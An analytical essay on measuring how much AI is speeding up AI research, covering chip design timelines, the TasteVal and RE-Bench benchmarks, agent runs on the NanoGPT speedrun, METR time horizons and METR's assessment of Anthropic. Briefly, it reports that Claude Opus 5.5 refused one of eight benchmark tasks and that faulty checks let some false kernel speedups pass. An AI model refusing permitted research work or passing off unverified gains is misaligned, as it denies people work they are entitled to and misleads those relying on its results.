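Most of the research on AI in chip design has tried to improve code writing or layout. A tenfold speedup in either one makes the project less than 20% faster. Raising the speedup in verification from 10 times to 50, the largest figure Synopsys claims, would save only another 0.8 months. After a tenfold speedup in all three stages, manufacturing and testing take up 46% of the shortened project.

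Errors can easily cancel these gains. Suppose a serious bug in the first chips takes a month to fix, and manufacturing and testing the chips again takes four more. Avoiding that second round would save more time than making layout ten times faster. A tool that wrote code ten times faster but caused one extra round would delay the project by 2.3 months overall.

In practice, stages overlap. Verification usually starts while designers are still writing code, so finishing the code sooner may save less time than the table suggests. But a team may instead use the time it saves to try more designs. It would then get a better chip on the old schedule, and a study that measured only time would miss the benefit.

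### The delay before a better chip helps

A new chip design can't speed up AI research until someone has manufactured the chip, installed it and written software for it. OpenAI began work on its Jalapeño chip in mid-2024 and sent it for manufacture in November 2025. By June 2026, engineering samples were running models in the lab, and OpenAI planned to deploy the first chips at the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the first production to come only in late 2027.

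In total, about 41 months passed between hiring the team and having large numbers of chips, and design took 16 of those months. If AI had made design ten times faster, the whole process would still have taken almost 27 months, a speedup of about 1.5 times.

Software improvements arrive much sooner. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI more than doubled Jalapeño's output at some settings in less than two weeks by improving its software. A revised version of the chip should deliver about 25% more performance per watt, but it was still in the factory nine months after the first tape-out. Developers will release many new AI models during a delay of several years, so the AI that helps design the next chip will improve largely without help from the current chip.

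Companies can release chips more often by starting a new design before the last one is in use, but this doesn't shorten the delay for each chip. If a company started a new design every year and the delay was 41 months, the fourth design after a chip would be the first to have that chip available in large numbers from the start. The effect also builds up gradually, because data centers keep their older chips. If a new chip did twice as much computing per watt as older chips and received a tenth of a company's power supply, the company's total computing would rise by 10%.

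Better chips can also speed up design directly. Synopsys says moving its PrimeSim circuit simulator from ordinary processors to Nvidia GPUs made it about 18 times faster. This is another vendor's figure, for one kind of simulation, but it is relevant to the bottleneck Architect Labs ran into, where agents have to wait for EDA software. Faster simulation would make those agents more useful even if the models behind them didn't improve.

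### Returns across successive designs

Little is known about whether each AI-assisted chip makes the next improvement easier or harder. Google reports larger gains from AlphaChip on each TPU generation, but not how much effort went into them. Jalapeño's second version showed a 25% improvement, but OpenAI's engineers had learned from testing the first version, and nobody has separated their contribution from AI's. Counts of tape-outs measure how widely customers use a tool, not whether its benefits are growing.

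Comparing finished chips across generations wouldn't settle the question, since a newer chip usually benefits from better manufacturing and memory as well as better design. Long-run estimates based on Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors per chip, combine all these improvements with the research effort of a whole industry.

As with AlphaChip, a company could measure returns more reliably by running each generation of its tools on the same block, with the same computing budget and engineering hours. If the first generation cut the block's power use by 10%, the second by a further 5% and the third by a further 2%, returns to better tools would be diminishing for that block. The company would also need to repeat the test on a new architecture, because any tool would have little left to improve in a block that engineers had already heavily optimized.

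## Measuring AI on machine-learning experiments

It would be expensive for a chip company to rerun every generation of its tools on the same block, but the equivalent test is fairly easy in machine learning. Researchers can give each new model the same problem and the same experiment compute, and have a score within days. However, they can compute that score in several ways, which can rank the same two runs differently.

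Suppose an AI agent and a human expert each get eight hours on one GPU to speed up a training script that takes 100 seconds to run. The agent reaches 70 seconds after using two hours of compute, and the expert reaches it after using four. After eight hours, the expert has reached 55 seconds and the agent 60. If the benchmark sets a fixed target of 50 seconds, both fail. If it compares their results after equal time, the expert wins. If it measures how much compute each needed to reach 70 seconds, the agent is twice as efficient.

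### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured efficiency per unit of experiment compute on eight open-ended tasks, including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages to train a small model. The score is the model's average error on clean text, with each language counting equally. The web text includes 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the Zulu.

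The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Human experts work through the same coding agent, so neither side gains from being better at programming. Each run gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU and up to 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, assigned at least two to each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

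A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier compares the average of the model's runs with the best expert attempt, so the model's lead over a typical expert is probably larger. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers vary greatly from task to task. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing the models and experts on the other seven gives almost the same result.

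GPT-4, released in 2023, had a multiplier of only 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

### Why efficiency rose faster than scores

The models' final results have improved much more slowly. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant change in this rate in December 2025.

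Both trends can be correct because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours of computing and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 11% higher than the expert at every point will reach 1.0 after 20 hours, which gives it a compute multiplier of 2, although its final score after 40 hours is only 1.11. If the expert had instead gone from 0.5 to 1.0 in the second 20 hours, the model would have needed to score twice as high throughout to get the same multiplier. A given advantage in score therefore produces a larger compute multiplier when the expert's curve is flatter.

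The scoring rule may also exaggerate the change around the time models overtook experts. It compares two runs at the final score of the weaker one, and counts that run's whole budget even if it stopped improving early. Suppose each run has a budget of 40 hours. If an expert makes no progress after 25 hours, and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2, though the expert needed only 1.25 times as much compute. With the roles reversed, the model's multiplier would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. A model that moved from slightly behind the expert to slightly ahead would therefore appear to have become four times as efficient. There is still a case for counting the whole budget, since all of it was used in trying to improve the score.

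An efficiency gain of 2.3 times would therefore benefit a laboratory short of computing power, but one looking for the best recipe for a large training run would care more about the final scores.

### What TasteVal leaves out

Having one agent design the experiments and another code them seems to work. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only designed the experiments. So the low scores of earlier models don't seem to come from having to work through another agent.

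The larger omission is that the tasks don't test the choice of problem. Every task supplies a question worth answering and a fast, reliable way to score the answer, and researchers at AI companies often have neither. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on four tasks, so that models had to build their own measure of progress. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. Still, both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that newer models cope better with a missing score.

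Models also produced few new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final solutions by how much they departed from published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. This matters less because none of the human experts' solutions contained one either. About 72% of the human solutions combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed a component.

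Experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in a training run. Mistaking noise for an improvement wastes an hour or two of computing on the small models in TasteVal, but it could waste far more at full scale.

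The comparison also omits cost, which makes AI look worse than it is. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while an expert's run cost $9,123. For the price of one expert run, a laboratory could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result, or let it reason for much longer.

### Whether agents still level off

Early agents gained little from extra time. In 2024, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that 61 experts also attempted. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours, split into separate attempts with only the best one counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Agents could quickly write and test a standard solution but struggled to build on what they had learned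 from it.

Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for learning from earlier experiments, because each fourfold increase in the number of attempts raises the expected best score by less than the one before. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 4 attempts averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3. A single long run can do better if each experiment makes the next one more useful.

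Newer models keep improving their solutions for longer. In TasteVal, GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 usually spent the rest of the budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Judging by their cost, the experts probably spent roughly 70 hours on each run, and Opus 5.5 still outperformed them. People therefore now need much longer than the eight hours in RE-Bench to overtake agents, at least on problems with a clear score.

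The best public evidence on much longer runs is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. In this version, the score is the number of training steps needed. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The agents had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and a record counted only if the average of eight training runs met the target.

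| Agent | Steps after 24 hours | Steps at the end | Length of run | Steps saved on the first day | Steps saved per day after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 280 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Agent) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 165 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 130 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days | 50 | 3 |

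Returns to run time diminished for every agent in the table, but only Muse Spark 1.1 nearly stopped improving. Fable 5 saved as many steps after the first day as during it, though the later savings took more than a week. By the end, it had closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Longer runs include more of the later days, when improvements are harder to find, so the last column isn't a fair ranking of the models.

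These examples are favorable because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising. A typical run would do worse. The human record is the work of many contributors over a long period, and nobody has timed an expert starting from the same point under the same conditions. The results show that current agents can make progress for days, but we can't tell from them whether an expert would make more.

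None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and most found similar ideas. The better agents differed mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated tests with borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. They seem to have been more careful than Fable 5.1 was in TasteVal, perhaps because Prime Intellect's instructions discussed noise and required eight training runs for a record. If so, better instructions could fix some of the weakness that Jaffe and Sherburn found.

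Extra thinking may help as well. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. Its compute efficiency rose by 38%, although the confidence interval includes zero improvement, and its total cost rose by 53%. That could be worthwhile for a laboratory with plenty of computing power for running models but little for experiments.

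Thinking is most valuable when it makes an experiment unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that noise allows. But accuracy has improved slowly, and on the current trend models wouldn't close 90% of the gap until 2030. So the doubling of the compute multiplier every three months doesn't seem to have come from a sudden improvement in predicting results.

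### METR's November 2026 update

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, uses human working time instead of compute. METR has skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, using a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding, so a horizon of 27 hours means it has that chance on tasks that take a person 27 hours. The model may take much more or less time than that.

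*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

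The update also includes work that a computer can't score, such as designing a new test of AI systems, so METR's staff judged the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at work that requires judgment, but nobody can say how fast, because these ratings have no natural unit that could double.

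The growth rate of the time horizon is more reliable than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the latest one anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

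A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it affects the recent trend much less, since horizons had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

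It is harder to tell how far the results apply to ordinary research. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for tasks inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, instead of using measured ones.

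A 33-fold gap equals about a year and a half of growth at METR's rate. But internal work does not seem to be following the benchmark at a fixed delay, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and the 3.6-month doubling time will be a poor measure of how quickly AI is taking over research as a whole.

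### From a faster kernel to faster training

Even on tasks that are easy to score, a large improvement can have little effect on how long a model takes to train. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google applied it to a kernel, a small program that carries out one frequently repeated calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplied large matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

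Those two numbers are enough to work out how much of the training time the kernel had taken. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. If f is the kernel's share of training time, then

f × 0.187 = 0.01

so f is about 0.053, or 5%. The other 95% of training took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened training by only about 5%.

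A 1% saving is still worth having on an expensive training run, and savings can compound. Fifty separate improvements that each cut the remaining training time by 1% would cut the total by 39%. But each improvement must come from a different part of the program or from a part that can still be improved further.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time by replacing months of work on a kernel with days of automated experiments. This gain is much larger than 1%, but it saves research effort, which speeds up AI progress only if the engineers use the freed time productively.

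Kernels suit this kind of search because a computer can time each attempt within seconds. In 2024, an agent in RE-Bench had already written a faster kernel than any of the human experts, though agents were still far behind on longer runs. But a speedup counts only if the new kernel computes the right answer, and faulty checks have let some false speedups through.

Training a whole model faster is a better test than speeding up one kernel, because the score includes the parts that didn't improve. In the main NanoGPT speedrun, which counts time instead of steps, contributors cut the record from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 90 seconds by March 2026. As of April 2026, the public leaderboard credited four recent records to AI agents, so people had found nearly all of that thirtyfold improvement. Prime Intellect's later results suggest agents could now find a larger share, but a reduction in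 steps doesn't guarantee the same reduction in time. Fable 5's final method needed 17% fewer steps than its starting method, but if each step took 10% longer, the run would be only 9% shorter.

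## Measuring whether a whole laboratory has sped up

A laboratory can write code faster and run better experiments without improving its models any faster, if another part of the work holds it back. The most direct check is to compare how quickly its models are improving with the rate in an earlier period. The most detailed public attempt at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

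### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

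*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that donors fund METR, which accepts no payment from the companies it assesses but uses their models for free.

### A scale that covers several years of models

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track models for long, because early models score near zero on a hard one and later models score near 100% on an easy one. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams. A common form is

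expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the parameter a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once, so each model needs to take only some of the benchmarks.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only sparse data connect the internal scores to Epoch's public ones, so a model's scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

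To measure a change of pace, Anthropic fits a line that can bend once:

index = k + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is a model's date and t₀ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. METR compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope before then and got an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

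*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. If the recent slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, the earlier slope was about 15 points a year. At that pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the progress it made in the year from October 2025.

### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of models around the line, but not for the possibility that a different line should have been drawn. When METR changed its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. METR's overall figure of about 2 is therefore a judgment, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true value were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared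 this judgment.

The choice of which models to include matters. With only public models, the data fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule this out, and says that including the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well.

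A jump matters because it may not happen again. Suppose a laboratory that had been gaining 15 points a year gains 29, or 1.9 times as many, and 6 of the 29 come from moving to a larger type of model. If it makes no such move the next year and its research continues at the same pace, it will gain 23 points, or 1.5 times the old pace.

METR's estimate also fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. If the recent slope is about 29 points a year in both calculations, the earlier slope must be about 21 for the industry and 15 for Anthropic. Most of the difference between the two estimates would then come from how fast models were improving before October 2025.

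METR offers two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores would exaggerate how quickly AI was already improving and 1.4 would be an underestimate. METR's public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

### Uneven points and well-specified tasks

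The ratio of two slopes is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as one lower down, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If each point gained since October 2025 took only three quarters as much research as an earlier one, 29 new points would equal about 22 old ones, and the acceleration would be 1.45. Progress on the public index has been close to a straight line for long periods, which is some reason to treat the points as roughly even, but it only shows that the scale was convenient in the past.

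Saturated benchmarks make this worse, and METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated. Under the formula, raising a score from 95% to 97% requires nearly seven times as large an increase in capability as raising it from 50% to 52%, so a few faulty questions can greatly change a top model's estimated capability. A perfect model will appear to have stopped improving if the answer key contains errors, and a model will appear to have improved sharply if its developer happens to train it on similar questions.

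The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to broader real-world capability is uncertain. Naam found a gap between time horizons on benchmarks and those on companies' internal work, which is a reason to take this uncertainty seriously. A laboratory could double its models' rate of improvement on checkable problems by training them on more such problems, without their research judgment improving any faster.

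### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Training compute could explain the steeper slope only if it had begun to grow faster, because Anthropic's compute was presumably growing before October 2025 too, and the earlier slope already includes the benefit of that growth. METR examined the company's data and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Other possible causes besides AI remain, such as better training methods, more researchers and more experiment compute.

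METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate.

If AI accounts for 80% of an overall acceleration A, and the causes multiply one another, AI's part is A^0.8. When the pace doubles, AI contributes a factor of 1.74 and everything else a factor of 1.15, so an 80% share doesn't mean that AI has increased the pace by 80%. The table shows how much AI's factor depends on its share and on the overall acceleration.

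| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if its share is 80% | Due to AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, also estimate an acceleration of about 1.7 times from METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

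METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's data support this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led under 1% of its research and development work in February, four months after the date where METR splits the trend. AI was clearly not running much of the research when the acceleration began, though it can also speed up work that people lead, for example by writing their code.

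The most specific rival explanation is a change in training methods. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward) points out that OpenAI's slope on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced these models. Coding agents were too weak then to have been the cause. Anthropic's slope didn't change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later.

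This would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 with all developers included. OpenAI had already made the industry's earlier slope steeper, so the later increase was smaller by comparison. The research organization Epoch AI likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributes it to reasoning models. It compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, which makes the result less dependent on choosing a convenient date for the trend to change.

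The timing of AI's contribution also fits poorly with METR's explanation. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. If the overall multiplier was 2 throughout, the contribution of everything else must have fallen from about 1.67 to 1.18 in six months. That is possible, since a new training method may give its largest gains early, but it would be quite a coincidence for one contribution to shrink just as the other grew. Alternatively, the overall multiplier may have been below 2 at first and above 2 later, which a single line fitted to a year of models would not show because it gives only the average.

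AI and reasoning training could both be responsible for the faster progress. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks AI has greatly increased research labor, but that some of the faster progress came from improvements becoming easier to find, as with reinforcement learning. METR's 80% figure deserves some weight because METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist did not. But the public evidence for faster progress is considerably stronger than the public evidence that AI caused most of it.

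Later results should help identify the main cause. If it was reasoning training, Anthropic's slope should level off at its new value, or fall as the easy gains run out. If it was AI, the slope should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless something else begins to limit it.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

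The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most serious loss. They could show whether Anthropic now needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and how quickly that amount is falling. This would be a better test of whether research has sped up than benchmark scores, which also rise when a company uses more compute for training or trains on tasks that resemble the tests. Readers also can't check METR's reasons for expecting that no bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year.

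Some doubt would remain even if all the evidence were published. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR disclosed some reasons for caution. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work. None of this suggests that METR's central estimate is wrong, and METR did criticize Anthropic's own reporting.

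### Anthropic's threshold of 2

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

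The first condition uses the fastest sustained rate as its baseline, which could be higher than the March 2024 to October 2025 average that METR used. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, a current pace of 29 would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. The second condition is easier to meet than METR's 80%, because it requires only a plausible link.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code the company merged. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because models had saturated its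 best task-based tests.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

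METR (2026) had found larger problems with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and said the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticized its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and people's general difficulty in estimating how much AI helps them. METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it. By August, Anthropic had moved to a better question, but its estimate, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, was too uncertain to show whether the company was above or below the cutoff of 2.

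In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had probably already met it. In an amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic's claim satisfies it, but the claim is a forecast and doesn't add a measurement to METR's.

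### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's September post also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If those models rate AI contributions too generously, the 26% figure is too high, although the rise from under 1% in February could still be real. The rise is less reliable if Anthropic used different models to rate different months.

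The share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much a laboratory has sped up, because the same share could accompany a substantial gain on the original work or almost none. Suppose people used to complete 100 tasks a month and still do, and Claude now leads another 35 small tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26%, but it hasn't taken over any of the original work. If it had instead taken over 26% of the original work without taking up anyone's time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

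How much a laboratory speeds up also depends on how important the AI-led tasks are. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while people still made nearly all the decisions that determine how good the next model is. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life".

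The measure is more useful for tracking a trend, provided Anthropic keeps the raters and categories fixed. It would be more informative if the company also reported hours, had people check a random sample of the ratings, and separated tasks Claude had taken over from new tasks.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There seems to be no comparable public assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise inside OpenAI, but according to Bot Mutiny they were testing how the company monitors its agents, not the speed of its research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve results show that AI can improve particular parts of training, but they don't measure the pace of the whole laboratory.

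The evidence on OpenAI is mixed. Its models began improving faster on the public index in 2024, before AI could have contributed much to the research. Naam found slow recent growth on OpenAI's internal tasks, which suggests that the lab hasn't sped up. But those data cover only a few months and a different kind of task, so they can't rule out an acceleration like Anthropic's.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers doesn't show whether any one laboratory has sped up. If Anthropic's models are now the best in the world, they will largely determine the recent slope of the industry's best scores, even if every other laboratory is improving at its old rate. METR would need to fit a separate trend for each company and include that company's unreleased models.

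Those separate trends would also be a good test of the cause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have capable coding agents, and OpenAI adopted reasoning training well before late 2025. If AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should be speeding up a second time, unless it uses its agents much less effectively. If OpenAI's slope has stayed the same since 2024, Anthropic's acceleration would look more like a delayed gain from reasoning training.

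## Working out how much faster the researchers must be

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that, because their work is only one input to progress. Measuring this speedup directly would require some researchers to do their whole job without AI, which few would now accept. Outsiders have instead inferred it by estimating the value of the staff's research from how much code they write, or by estimating how much labor would be needed to explain how fast the models are improving.

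### What Anthropic's code figures count

*When AI builds itself* says Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa gives the same multiple for code merged per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026, but uses a 2021 to 2024 baseline. The baseline matters because coding agents were already spreading in 2025.

The figure is the number of lines of code divided by the number of people who contributed any in the past twelve months. It is a mean, so a few people running many agents could raise it a lot while the typical contributor gained much less.

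In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from the same filing that Claude now writes 90% of the code. The 45-fold figure probably doesn't continue Kwa's series, which gives 2.5 times the baseline for the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 for the second. If it did, output would have risen 5.6-fold in one quarter, after rising 1.4-fold in the quarter before. Some of the jump may come from using a different baseline and dividing by engineers instead of all contributors.

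Some of the increase may be real, though. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. It also tracked the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, so hiring different people can't explain the whole increase.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

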